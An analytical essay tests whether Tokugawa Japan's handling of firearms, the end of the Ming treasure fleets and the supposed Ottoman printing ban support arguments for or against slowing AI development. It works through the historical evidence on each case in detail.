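# Japanese guns, Ming fleets and the case for slowing AI: how far the historical analogies hold

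## The historical cases and the argument built on them

According to a familiar account, some past states gave up working technologies that they knew how to use. The best-known examples are Japan, whose rulers turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century, and Ming China, whose court stopped sending out the world's largest ocean-going fleets in the fifteenth. Some writers argue that if those governments could do without guns and great ships, present-day governments could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of slowing AI tell some of the same stories to show the harm such a choice does, and often add one about an Ottoman ban on the printing press.

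In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues that people who think nobody can hold back a powerful technology have overlooked much of the historical record. He cites a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled a unified Japan from 1603 to 1868, and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled. He does not claim that the record shows how to hold back AI.

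His examples include both renunciation and other forms of restraint. Renunciation happens when a society that has a technology and can use it stops using or developing it, wholly or in part. Restraint is broader and includes delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology, whether or not anyone ever used it. If the story about Japan's guns is true, it is a case of renunciation, whereas forgoing a bomb that nobody had built is only restraint.

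### The stories as people usually tell them

In 1543, two Portuguese adventurers came ashore in Japan with guns. In the geographer Jared Diamond's account, given in his 1999 talk *How to Get Rich*, they shot a duck, and a nobleman who saw it bought both guns and had his swordsmith copy them. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and the copies multiplied. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, the book that made the story famous, reports that one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle by 1575, and that the force that invaded Korea some twenty years later had 40,000. Then the country went back to the sword. The samurai, the warrior class, had spent their lives learning to fight with blades, and they hated a weapon that let a briefly trained peasant kill them from a distance. In Diamond's account, they licensed a hundred gun factories, then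 fewer, then three, and cut the output of those three to a hundred guns a year, then ten, then three. He says Japan had no guns left when Commodore Perry's American ships arrived in 1853.

People who like the story of Japan giving up guns disagree about what happened. Watt dates the start of the retreat to 1603, while Kirkus Reviews (1979) puts it after 1637. Maas calls it a ban, but the Kirkus reviewer, who was reviewing Perrin's book, wrote that the Japanese got rid of guns without ever officially outlawing them.

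In the Chinese case, the Ming court sent out seven fleets under Admiral Zheng He between 1405 and 1433, which reached India, Arabia and the east coast of Africa. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) puts a typical expedition at more than 300 vessels and 28,000 people, with some "treasure ships" over 400 feet long. Diamond attributes the end of the voyages to a single decision. He argues that a new emperor sided with a court faction hostile to the navy and ordered the shipyards dismantled, and that nobody elsewhere in China could carry on because the emperor ruled the whole country. In harsher versions, the government burned the fleet and imprisoned merchants. One of these, from Human Progress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, conflates the end of the fleets with the *haijin*, the sea bans by which the Ming limited private overseas trade.

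Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told the Ottoman story at a business conference in Abu Dhabi, as reported by Hetzner (2023) in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*. In his telling, calligraphers warned Sultan Selim I that the printing press would cost them their jobs, and religious scholars warned of false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers, who did not know what the press would do, suggested banning it and watching what happened to other societies. The sultan refused the press in 1515, he said, and the Middle East went without it for 200 years. Al Olama himself drew the parallels with AI, citing job losses, misinformation and fear of the unknown. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also invoked a ban on printing in June 2026, when he attacked American limits on foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced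 AI models (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

Historians dispute all three versions. Tamara Enomoto reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that Japanese historians have argued against Perrin's version since the 1980s and hold that both villagers and warriors went on owning guns. The Ming voyages ended largely because emperors and officials quarrelled over money, and the court was already restricting private trade while the fleets sailed. Blair and Zeghal report in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (2025) that Schwartz, a historian, checked the early sources for the printing ban and found one European traveller who had reported it, but no surviving official document confirming his account.

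### Four uses of an old case

How much the historians' findings weaken an argument depends on what the writer uses the historical case to show. Writers use these cases in at least four ways, each of which relies on different facts.

The most modest argument from these cases is the existence proof, in which a single case refutes the claim that something never happens. Perrin, by Watt's account, thought that Japan's abandonment of the gun proved technology controllable, contrary to the view that we will inevitably do whatever we learn to do. One true case is enough, and it need not resemble AI, but the Japanese must have had working guns and a reason to go on using them, and must have stopped by choice. If they used fewer guns only because they had stopped fighting wars, they resisted no temptation and the case refutes very little. An opponent can also retreat to a narrower claim that Japan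 does not refute, for instance that no state gives up a useful weapon while armed rivals stand at its border.

Other writers want a base rate, meaning how often people stopped a technology when they had the chance and some reason to do so. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, though he says many need much more study. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for stricter cases, in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the historical record as evidence that bans rarely last. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, he lists guns and large sailing ships among the many inventions that societies have banned on a wide scale, along with crossbows, bathtubs and vaccines, nearly all of which are still with us.

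A list of successes, however long, doesn't show how often people manage to hold back a technology. To work that out, someone also has to count the failures and the technologies nobody tried to stop, and decide which cases belong on the list. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog includes the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years, seemingly because nobody thought of it. I doubt many people would call that a decision to hold back a technology.

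Some writers treat the Japanese case as a model to copy. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin offers Japan's experiment as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. A course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly asked students what they could learn from Japan "to save ourselves from destruction and dehumanization" (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2003). Using the case this way requires knowing not only that the guns went away, but also why they did and whether that cause is available today. A government could copy Japan's licences if they caused the decline, but the licences are irrelevant if the cause was two centuries of peace.

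Finally, the historical cases serve as cautionary tales about what a society loses by giving up a technology. Human Progress blames Ming restrictions for helping to put China centuries behind Europe, and warns that a pause in AI could set the United States back by decades. This argument holds only if the restrictions caused the decline, and judging that requires some idea of how China would have fared if it had kept its fleets at sea.

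Using a ban as a cautionary tale concedes that a government can stop a technology, since it could hardly have suffered for stopping it otherwise. One state can stop a technology at home and suffer for it while the rest of the world carries on, so someone can consistently say both that bans are futile and that a ban ruined the Ottomans, even though the two claims seem to conflict. Al Olama describes the Ottoman case this way.

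### What there is to slow

Developers create the AI systems at issue by training them. They start with a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and a program repeatedly adjusts these so that the system's output better matches the training data or scores higher under a set rule. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Training requires compute, meaning time on specialised chips. A leading model can need many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and few organisations can pay for that.

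A trained model's weights are a file that anyone with suitable hardware can run, and running one copy takes far less compute than training did. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can withdraw the model or refuse a customer. The developer of an open-weight model has published the file for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and cannot recall the copies. Meta has since moved away from releasing open weights, and the leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. A government that wants to slow AI might therefore restrict the training of new models, their release, or their use, but success at one does not bring success at the others.

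"Slowing AI" covers proposals that differ widely in duration. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It did not call for a halt to all AI development, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* points out. Protesters who marched through London in February 2026 wanted a pause until legislative safeguards and democratic controls were in place, according to Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Maas considers a halt until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align advanced AI (make it act in keeping with human values), and also the permanent relinquishment of some kinds of AI.

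What the historical cases need to show depends on how long the proposed halt would last. *Technology is both constructive and destructive* (Caterina Fake, 2011) reports Kelly's conclusion that prohibitions only postpone a technology. That is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but no objection to a six-month pause, whose supporters are asking for a postponement. Most of these proposals also concern systems that do not exist yet, whereas the Japanese and Chinese stories are about people giving up something they already had. It isn't obvious whether giving up a technology is harder than not building it. A state that has used a weapon knows what it is giving up, but it also has gunsmiths and gunners who want to keep their trade.

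### Analogy and disanalogy

To argue by analogy is to reason from a past case, the source, to a present one, the target. If the target shares certain features with the source, it will probably, or at least could, have the same outcome. The argument from Japan might go like this. Japan had a strong central government, a ruling class with reason to fear guns, and a small number of workshops that made them, and its guns dwindled. Present-day states have strong governments and some reason to fear advanced AI, and a small number of firms make the chips it runs on. They could therefore limit AI. This conclusion is only as good as the link between those features and the outcome. If the small number of workshops had little to do with the decline of guns, the small number of chipmakers does not strengthen the analogy.

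A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference. A matchlock, the standard Japanese gun, was fired with a smouldering cord and an AI model runs on electricity, but that difference doesn't affect the inference. When Watt doubted Perrin's conclusion in 1979, he named some differences that might matter: the Japanese gave up their guns during a long peace, in a feudal society, in a "closed" nation. Diamond explains the change entirely by the last of these. He says European princes who banned firearms were either conquered by a neighbour who had kept his guns, or saw their mistake and got guns again from a neighbour.

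AI may also differ from the historical technologies in how easily it can be copied. The University of Michigan School of Information contrasts nuclear weapons, which take great resources to build and have stayed in eight or nine countries, with digital tools, which are easy to share. For example, hacking techniques developed by the US National Security Agency leaked, and China, Russia and North Korea have used them in attacks. Model weights are digital too. But hardware differs in a way that can help the case for slowing AI, because no ordinary workshop can copy a leading AI chip the way a Japanese swordsmith could copy a Portuguese gun.

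A difference between a historical case and the present can undermine one use of the case without affecting another. Japan's isolation doesn't affect the claim that a state once gave up the gun, but it greatly weakens the argument that the United States or China should do the same, since each has the other to worry about.

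## Japanese firearms under the Tokugawa

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was uniting Japan after a century of civil war, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. This "sword hunt" brought in few guns, though popular accounts of Japanese gun control often begin with it. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026), a survey in the *International Journal of Asian Studies*, lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears collected from Kaga province, but no firearms. A district near Osaka gave up 26 guns in 1590, along with nearly 3,000 blades. Enomoto points out that the order's first article names guns but its second mentions only swords, and that the order's main purpose was to distinguish warriors from villagers. It did not restrict gunmakers, and many low-ranking soldiers took their guns home to their villages.

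The Tokugawa, who won control of Japan in 1600, worried more about the regional lords, or daimyo. The daimyo kept their lands and armies, and several had just fought on the losing side. Most of the controls that followed made it harder for a lord to arm for another war.

### The controls in order

In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, near Lake Biwa, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths, who worked in the village of Kunitomo, could not travel to other provinces or pass on their methods, and they had to report every gun sale in advance to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Ieyasu, the founder of the shogunate, later posted a gun magistrate there to enforce the rules and keep the smiths from leaving. By 1632 similar officials oversaw gunpowder and ammunition. On paper, lords could no longer buy guns without the shogun knowing. Around 1625 four master families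 and forty ordinary ones worked at Nagahama, and the shogunate was in effect their only customer.

The order left the workshops at Sakai, a port next to Osaka, open, and some smiths moved there when Nagahama ran short of work. The shogunate governed Sakai directly, so it could watch the trade there. It had less control further away. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of land and tourism, the lord of Sendai in the north secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking. He then set up his own works, which produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

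Galindo García writes that the Nagahama smiths received a stipend whether or not they produced guns, so they had no need to sell any on the side. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blogger's retelling of Perrin's story and of his critics, lupusyonderboy writes that the shogun paid them to do nothing. *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, Murase's student thesis on the Kunitomo gunsmiths, gives a more complicated history of the village. Murase describes a stipend of 174 koku of rice, granted around 1615. (A koku, about 180 litres, fed one person for roughly a year.) The headmen took 90 koku and left the rest for everyone else. The ordinary smiths asked for orders, and an official refused. The headmen asked again, offering to give back the stipend in return for work. The shogunate then agreed to take 580 koku worth of guns a year instead of paying the stipend.

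If Murase is right, the shogunate only briefly paid these smiths to be idle, and afterwards controlled them as their main buyer. Murase also distrusts a letter dated 1608 that promises the smiths a living. It survives only as a copy that the headmen's faction handed over in 1812, during a quarrel about their privileges, and it mentions four elders who took office only in 1633 or later.

The shogunate closed Japan to most foreign trade in the 1630s. It adopted its isolation policies in 1635, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to Dejima, a small island at Nagasaki. Japan had been making its own guns for ninety years, so the closure had little effect on the main supply. But it cut off imported guns, which mattered most to the western lords who had grown rich on trade with the continent. It also meant that Japanese smiths saw new European designs only when a Dutch captain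 brought one as a gift.

Other rules left the lords less money for weapons. From 1635 each lord had to travel regularly to Edo, live there in style and leave his wife and heir there as hostages when he went home. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads also searched travellers for guns being taken into the city.

At Sakai, the approval of gun orders became routine paperwork. *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 2023), a study of the town's blade smiths and gunsmiths, describes a 1696 agreement under which smiths had to tell the Sakai magistrate at once of any order for a gun firing a ball of about 38 grams or more. Orders for smaller guns could be reported monthly. At the end of each year, the guild's elders handed in a book of all orders, shop sales and repairs.

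Officials watched gun orders closely. In 1743 the keeper of Osaka castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns, and two smiths had to explain themselves. They had actually agreed to repair 250 old ones. After that, any order for 50 guns or more needed a written statement.

### What the gunsmiths produced

Galindo García gives Nagahama's output as 53 large matchlocks and 334 small ones between 1625 and 1673, then 34 large and 250 small between 1706 and 1714. If these are totals, forty-four families together made about eight guns a year in the first period and about 32 a year in the second, although the article presents the figures as a decline.

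The numbers make more sense as yearly orders. According to lupusyonderboy, the shogunate had a standing order in 1673 for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, which later fell to 35 and 250. Murase's figures support this reading. The shogunate ordered 100 guns from the village in 1633 alone, and its 1672 order cost 501 ryō (gold coins). That would be more than 60 ryō per gun for eight guns, or one and a half per gun for 334 small ones. Nine Sakai smiths overhauled 150 guns for 108 ryō in 1751, so one and a half ryō is a believable price for a new gun and 60 is not.

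Nagahama was probably making nearly 200 guns a year in the early 1670s. Galindo García adds the figures up to 671 guns between 1625 and 1714 and calls that negligible for about a million potential owners. At the 1673 rate, the smiths would have passed that total in under four years. That output was still small by wartime standards, since 32 years of such orders would not have armed the 10,000 gunners who reportedly fought at Nagashino in 1575.

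Sakai, Nagahama's rival, made far more guns. By Galindo García's figures, its smiths produced about 290 a year in the 1620s, 3,883 in 1653, 2,483 in 1657 and around 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Half a century after the shogunate had supposedly concentrated all gunmaking at Nagahama, Sakai was making more than eight times as many guns as it had in the 1620s. The trade then collapsed, though for the Genroku era (1688–1704) the article gives about 500 guns in one paragraph and fewer than 50 in the next, citing the same book for both.

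Yabuta's evidence supports the figure of 500. A 1694 register from Sakai lists gun orders for each year from 1652, and they decline to below 500 in the Genroku years. With 70 to 100 workshops in the town, that meant only five to seven orders each, and Yabuta grants that such numbers suit the title of Perrin's book. The register counts orders rather than finished guns and does not separate new guns from repairs, so the number of new guns could have been well under 500, but nothing in it suggests that the town's total was 50.

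For the next half-century the smiths lived mainly on repairs. Entries survive for sixteen of the years between 1708 and 1742, and only four of those years include new guns, 40 or 50 at a time. The lords of Takatori, a domain near Nara, sent in 349 guns for repair over four separate years. Yabuta suspects that many lords were overhauling armouries they had filled a century earlier, which would suggest that they had not given up guns.

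Orders for new guns then recovered. In 1746 the Sakai smiths won permission to make guns for farmers and hunters. The account books of one workshop, the Inoue house, cover 1752 to 1871 and show new orders rising from around 30 a year to more than 200 in the early 1840s. The town's whole trade was growing by the end of the period. Yabuta counts nineteen gunsmith houses in 1842, with 239 lords among their regular customers, and more than 1,500 orders across the town in 1861–63. The Inoue may still have taken some customers from their neighbours, as Hayashi (2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, reports that Sakai's five old gunsmith houses declined as the Inoue grew.

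Even good figures for Sakai and Nagahama would not give national output. Galindo García notes that by the eighteenth century provincial smiths had taken over much of the rural market, and that villagers also bought unregistered "hidden guns". The number of these hidden guns is unknown.

### Who kept guns

Galindo García repeats an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation during the Tokugawa period. He also mentions a Portuguese traveller, Mendes Pinto, who put the number at 300,000 in 1556. The difference between the two figures is not evidence of disarmament, because Mendes Pinto's is probably too high. To make 300,000 guns within thirteen years of the arrival of the first Portuguese ones, Japanese smiths would have had to produce about 23,000 a year, roughly six times Sakai's output in 1653.

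Galindo García thinks most of the guns in circulation were left over from the civil wars. This may underestimate production in Sakai, whose gunsmiths could have added tens of thousands in the 1650s and 1660s if most of their orders were for new guns.

Many of the owners were farmers, who used guns to hunt or to scare boar and deer off their crops. Enomoto reports that 955 households in the mountain villages of Shiiba, in the south, had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. A farmer usually held his gun under a licence, which took the form of a wooden plaque, and the gun legally belonged to his lord. The village kept track of licences and could revoke them. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year but lost it because his neighbours thought him selfish.

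The authorities also confiscated guns, especially under Tsunayoshi, the fifth shogun. In 1685 he forbade anyone to use a gun without the local lord's permission, and two years later he created a commissioner to find unregistered guns around Edo. Enomoto cites the domain of Matsumoto, where in 1687 villagers held more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. In Galindo García's breakdown of what looks like the same survey, officials took 500 of the 1,040 guns they inspected. In Kishū, south of Osaka, officials licensed nearly 7,000 guns and confiscated 8,013. Enomoto is right that the villages stayed armed, but the seizures were substantial.

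Shooting at people did become rare. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose people took up bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto reports that Japanese historians also find an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Protesters brought guns and used them to signal. A lord who shot at his own peasants risked punishment from the shogunate and the loss of his standing with the people who paid his taxes.

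The main exception was the uprising at Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637–38, in which both sides fired to kill. After the rebels' defeat, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his lands. His successor gave them back in 1639.

### Peace or policy

Perrin attributed the gun's decline to the samurai's hatred of it and to state control. lupusyonderboy collects the main replies. The historian Conrad Totman wrote in a review of Perrin's book that "Guns went out of style because war ended." The military historian Peter Lorge also thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and denies that the Japanese gave them up at all. Alexander Astroth rejects peace as the explanation. He argues that manufacture and innovation stopped in the seventeenth century because the shogunate "deliberately" ended them, and that once the lords could not get guns at home or abroad, the shogunate had no need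 to make any for itself.

The Japanese historians, in Enomoto's summary, object that Perrin worked without the archives and tried to explain something that had not happened. On their evidence, historians should instead explain why people with so many weapons used them so little on each other.

The cultural part of Perrin's case is the weakest. Between 1608 and 1621 eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship, and by the end of the period there were more than 200. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual gun salute. Tsunayoshi had to urge his samurai to practise archery, riding and swordsmanship as well as shooting. Warriors seem to have objected much more to commoners having guns than to guns themselves. lupusyonderboy defends a milder version of Perrin's idea, that the government could restrict guns so easily because samurai were less attached to them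 than to swords. When a later government banned the wearing of swords in public, the largest samurai rebellion of the era broke out within a year.

The dates fit Astroth's account poorly. If the rules of 1607 had stifled manufacture, gunmaking at Sakai should have been shrinking by the 1620s. The Sakai register begins only in 1652, but its best year is 1653. Galindo García links the later slumps to new edicts, one in 1657 and then Tsunayoshi's in the 1680s. The 1657 edict covered only the region around Edo, and the slump he connects with it came only in the years just before 1673. Tsunayoshi's edicts applied to the whole country and are a more plausible cause of the slump linked to them. The Inoue account books also show that manufacture did not cease in the seventeenth century.

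Peace does not fit the dates perfectly as an explanation either, because the last serious fighting ended in 1638, fifteen years before Sakai's best recorded year. But lords may have kept stocking their armouries for a while after the wars, and guns that are not used in battle last a long time. That would account for the long decline in orders and all the repairs that followed. Peace also helps to explain the recovery, which began under the same system of reports and approvals. Yabuta connects the later growth with a shogunal campaign to encourage martial training and with alarm at Russian ships coming south.

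In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) argues against historians who credit gunpowder with creating Europe's large infantry armies and the strong states behind them. He uses Japan as a test because guns arrived there on a known date, 1543, so if they caused these changes, the changes should have come afterwards. He finds that Japanese lords had already built stronger governments and bigger armies of foot soldiers, and that guns were a useful addition to forces that could already drill and obey.

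He then applies the same reasoning to the Tokugawa. The domains kept their own armies but had stopped competing, so nobody had a reason to pay for better weapons. "Change was no longer in the interest of the rulers of Japan," he writes. In this account, the shogunate had already removed the rivalry that drove the arms race, so it did not have to suppress one.

Morillo's explanation fits the evidence best, but it does not fully replace Astroth's. The shogunate kept the peace partly by controlling the lords, so the two causes are hard to separate. But if guns had simply become irrelevant, the lord of Sendai would not have built a secret gun works, and a rumour about 800 guns would not have alarmed the keeper of Osaka castle. At least some lords still wanted guns, or the shogunate thought they did.

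### The rearmament of the 1850s and 1860s

When Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, Japan had plenty of guns, nearly all of them matchlocks, and people who knew how to make more. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, traces what happened next through surviving weapons and orders. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets of a newer Dutch type, fired by a small explosive cap instead of a smouldering cord. By 1861 gunnery teachers working under contract had delivered 8,000. lupusyonderboy, following Astroth, writes that the gun industry had withered away and that rearmament came too late, but this is too gloomy, at least for simple muskets.

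Western firearms kept improving as Japan tried to catch up. Western armies were changing to rifles, whose barrels have spiral grooves that spin the bullet and keep it straight. In a British trial that Hoya cites, twenty men fired ten shots each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. At 300 yards they scored 32 hits with smooth-barrelled muskets and 110 with rifles. At 400 yards they scored 9 with muskets and 105 with rifles. In 1861 the shogunate's officials planned to make 2,000 rifles on an American pattern. Within a few years there were rifles that loaded from the back, so that a soldier could reload lying down, but Japanese workshops could not make them.

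In February 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful domain in the far south-west, watched a contest between matchlocks and an American rifle that loaded from the back. The matchlock master and his best pupils fired at a metal plate 200 yards away and mostly missed, and the few balls that hit left faint white marks. Then an eleven-year-old boy fired the rifle. Three of his shots missed the bullseye, but all of them sank halfway into the metal. In 1867 and 1868 Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants at Nagasaki.

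Orders for Sakai's guns fell steeply after 1865. The shogunate had already stopped ordering guns from Kunitomo in 1851, and according to Murase, hardly anyone in the village had studied Western guns.

As Romanchev (2024) observes, the Japanese used the new weapons on one another, not on foreigners, in the civil war that brought down the shogunate. Satsuma and Chōshū, both old enemies of the Tokugawa, led the winning side and had adopted rifles with great determination. The shogunate had also been reorganising its army around rifles, but by then it was too weak to rearm the country without letting the domains rearm themselves. Within fifteen years of Perry's arrival, it had lost the control over the lords that had kept the peace for two centuries.

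### Abandonment, monopoly or frozen development

Farmers, hunters and warriors in Tokugawa Japan kept guns, lords maintained their armouries, and the shogunate expected lords to have guns ready. In 1633, for example, the lord of Mibu, north of Edo, had to keep 80 guns in store in case the shogun needed them for a war. "Abandonment" is therefore the wrong word for what happened to Japanese guns. It better describes what happened to warfare between Japanese armies, but those armies stopped fighting each other with swords and every other weapon as well as guns.

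The shogunate wanted a monopoly in 1607 and perhaps had one at Nagahama, but "licensing" would be a more accurate term for the country as a whole. Sakai's gunsmiths sold to lords everywhere under supervision, and Sendai and the village smiths worked outside the system when they could.

The claim of "frozen development" is much better supported. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock remained the dominant firearm for more than three centuries, long after newer designs had replaced it in the West. Smiths improved it with lighter barrels and screws in the lock but did not adopt another mechanism, though they could have. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which strike their own spark and need no burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained curiosities. None of these accounts mentions a decree against them, and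 with no enemy to fight, there was little reason to switch.

The authorities did intervene in one case. In 1818 Kunitomo Ikkansai, a gunsmith from the village, examined a broken Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had failed to repair. He took it apart, drew it, and repaired it in about a month. The next year he built his own for a lord, who was delighted but wanted it kept quiet because he expected the shogunate to ban such weapons if word spread. Ikkansai made fourteen of them, by Murase's account, and the shogunate banned them in 1820.

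## Ming voyages, sea bans and Ottoman printing

The Ming bans on private seafaring, or *haijin*, were separate from the decision to end the Ming voyages and predated it, though popular accounts often merge the two. The first Ming emperor imposed the earliest ban in 1371, 34 years before Zheng He first sailed, and the court began to relax it soon after the voyages ended.

### The fleets and who paid for them

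In 1405, just after Zheng He left on his first voyage, the court ordered more than 1,000 ocean-going ships, including 48 treasure ships. Elleman adds in his *Editor's Preface* to Lo Jung-pang's history of the early Ming navy that many of the men on board were soldiers. They were there to press foreign rulers into sending envoys, and they fought in Sumatra, Java, Burma, Sri Lanka and Siam. By Lo's count, the fleets brought almost forty states into China's sphere of influence.

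The Yongle emperor (reigned 1403–1424) launched the voyages. He also built a new capital at Beijing, rebuilt the Grand Canal to supply it, fought five campaigns against the Mongols and annexed Annam, in what is now Vietnam. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, explains how the fleets helped him raise the money for all of this.

The palace and the government shared a set of treasuries. Eunuchs, who served the emperor personally, held the keys, and officials kept the accounts. This worked under the dynasty's founder, who was as thrifty as his officials. Yongle put senior eunuchs in charge of the treasuries and others, including Zheng He, in command of the fleets. His edicts let the commanders draw money and goods directly. Whatever they brought home went into stores that eunuchs controlled, so the officials had to fund each voyage but received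 none of the proceeds. These stores were large. In 1436, after the voyages had ended, officials used the new emperor's name to make one eunuch hand over three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, which yields a red dye.

### Three attempts to stop the voyages

In 1421 lightning set fire to three new halls of the palace in Beijing. The Yongle emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They complained about his wars and spending but focused on the voyages, probably because an attack on his whole programme would have enraged him. He suspended the voyages and the building of sea-going ships. The fire went out four days later, and the officials concluded they had been right.

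Yongle also jailed leading critics, including Xia Yuanji, who ran the empire's finances. Early in 1424 he ordered another voyage, and he died six months later. His son, who owed the throne to the officials' support, promised in his first decree to end the voyages but died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, restarted them in 1430, immediately after Xia's death.

Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to a boy of eight. Officials took control and abolished the post of commandant of sea-going vessels, disbanded its troops and moved marines to river transport. They cancelled most official manufacture of silk, porcelain and ironware, which had supplied the export trade, and took the treasuries back from the eunuchs. In 1436 they gave the emperor a separate income, 15 per cent of the tax grain converted into silver, so that he would not draw on the rest. This was the third attempt in fourteen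 years to end the voyages, and it was made while the emperor was a child, though Diamond describes it as a single decision by a new emperor.

### Cost, Mongols, eunuchs and budgets

Historians most often blame the expense. By the end of Yongle's reign the government was printing money to pay its debts and buying materials on credit or at very low prices, and many scholars think the economy was close to collapse. Siu accepts this but does not think the voyages caused it. The voyages took a fairly small part of the budget, and he estimates that the court resold pepper in China at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent. That figure covers only one commodity and does not show whether the trade paid for the ships and crews. The ministries lost money even on profitable voyages, because the palace kept the profit.

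Other historians point to the northern frontier. Lo argues that the court moved its military resources from sea to land after 1449, when the Mongols destroyed a Ming army and captured the emperor. But by then officials had been dismantling the navy for fourteen years, and Yongle had earlier fought the Mongols and sent out fleets in the same reign. The defeat does help explain why no later emperor revived the voyages. Elleman also cites the loss of Annam in 1427, but Xuande ordered the last voyage three years later.

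Diamond's story of a struggle between court factions is closer to the truth, though it leaves out what the factions were fighting over. In Siu's account, officials opposed the eunuchs because the emperor was using eunuchs to take control of public money. This fits the timing well, because the voyages stopped in 1424 and 1435, when emperors depended on their officials, and resumed under emperors who did not. The halt of 1421 fits less well, since Yongle was a strong ruler, but he reversed it as soon as he felt able to.

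Besides money, Siu lists the decline of piracy after the 1420s, the economic pressure left by Yongle's reign and ideological objections. None of these explanations, including his own, involves the officials rejecting large ships as a dangerous technology. They wanted to stop an expensive state programme that they did not control.

### The burned fleet and what survived

According to Siu, officials ordered sea-going ships broken up or converted into "fast boats" that could not sail the deep sea, but Siu does not describe any ships being burned. The court's records mention this order only for Zhejiang province, although Siu takes it as evidence of a wider effort. When the Chenghua emperor, who reigned from 1465 to 1487, asked about the voyages, senior officials ordered the government's archives on them destroyed to dissuade him from sending new fleets. The story of the burned ships may be a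 garbled memory of the archives' destruction, but that is only a guess.

The state lost its ocean-going fleets and, with them, any reason to build ships more than 400 feet long. In 1439 the young emperor wanted to build a new ship for envoys from the Ryukyu Islands. His officials objected, so he gave the envoys one of three ships the Fujian government already had. But China still knew how to build sea-going vessels. The court had one built for envoys from Java in 1447, and coastal guards kept patrolling.

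Private sailors also carried on, and Siu thinks they did better once the state fleets had gone. In the second half of the fifteenth century, merchants travelled abroad and openly sold foreign goods in the south-eastern ports, according to a Korean shipwrecked there. Much of this was smuggling, which local officials tolerated. Diamond's claim that nobody in China could continue once the emperor had decided is true of treasure ships, which only the court could pay for, but not of overseas trade.

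### What the sea bans prohibited

The ban of 1371 confined legal foreign trade to tribute missions, in which foreign envoys brought gifts to the court and received goods in return. The dynasty's founder worried about Japanese pirates and Chinese rebels who might join them. Under Yongle, the ban also protected the palace's trade from competitors.

Siu illustrates this second purpose with two requests from the coast. In 1431 officials in Zhejiang asked the court to let local people fish in coastal waters. Xuande, who was planning another expedition, refused. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court approved the same request from another coastal province. Fishing permits were useful cover for private traders, and the court began to discover smuggling gangs at about this time.

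Piracy and rebellion then spread along the coast, and the court renewed the ban in 1449 and twice more by 1460. By this time the dispute was between the central government, which wanted a quiet coast while it faced the Mongols, and provincial officials, who wanted trade. The provincial officials gradually got their way. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472, and from the 1490s the court let foreign merchants trade in Guangdong. In 1567 it legalised private overseas trade, with Yuegang in Fujian as the licensed port.

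The Ming court imposed another ban in 1626. The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, imposed its own and at one stage moved coastal people inland. The Kangxi emperor lifted the prohibition in 1684. There were nearly sixty years of legal trade after 1567 and many local exceptions before it, so the *haijin* was not one continuous ban.

### The missing Ottoman decrees

Sultan Bayezid II is supposed to have issued the first of the missing decrees against printing in 1483 or 1485, and his son Selim I to have renewed it in 1515, with death as the penalty. Schwartz traced the claim to the traveller André Thevet, a French friar who published it in 1584, about a century after the supposed first decree. Blair (2023), in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, describes Thevet as unreliable and says he knew no Arabic. He had once published another man's account of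 a voyage to the New World without credit, and the man sued him.

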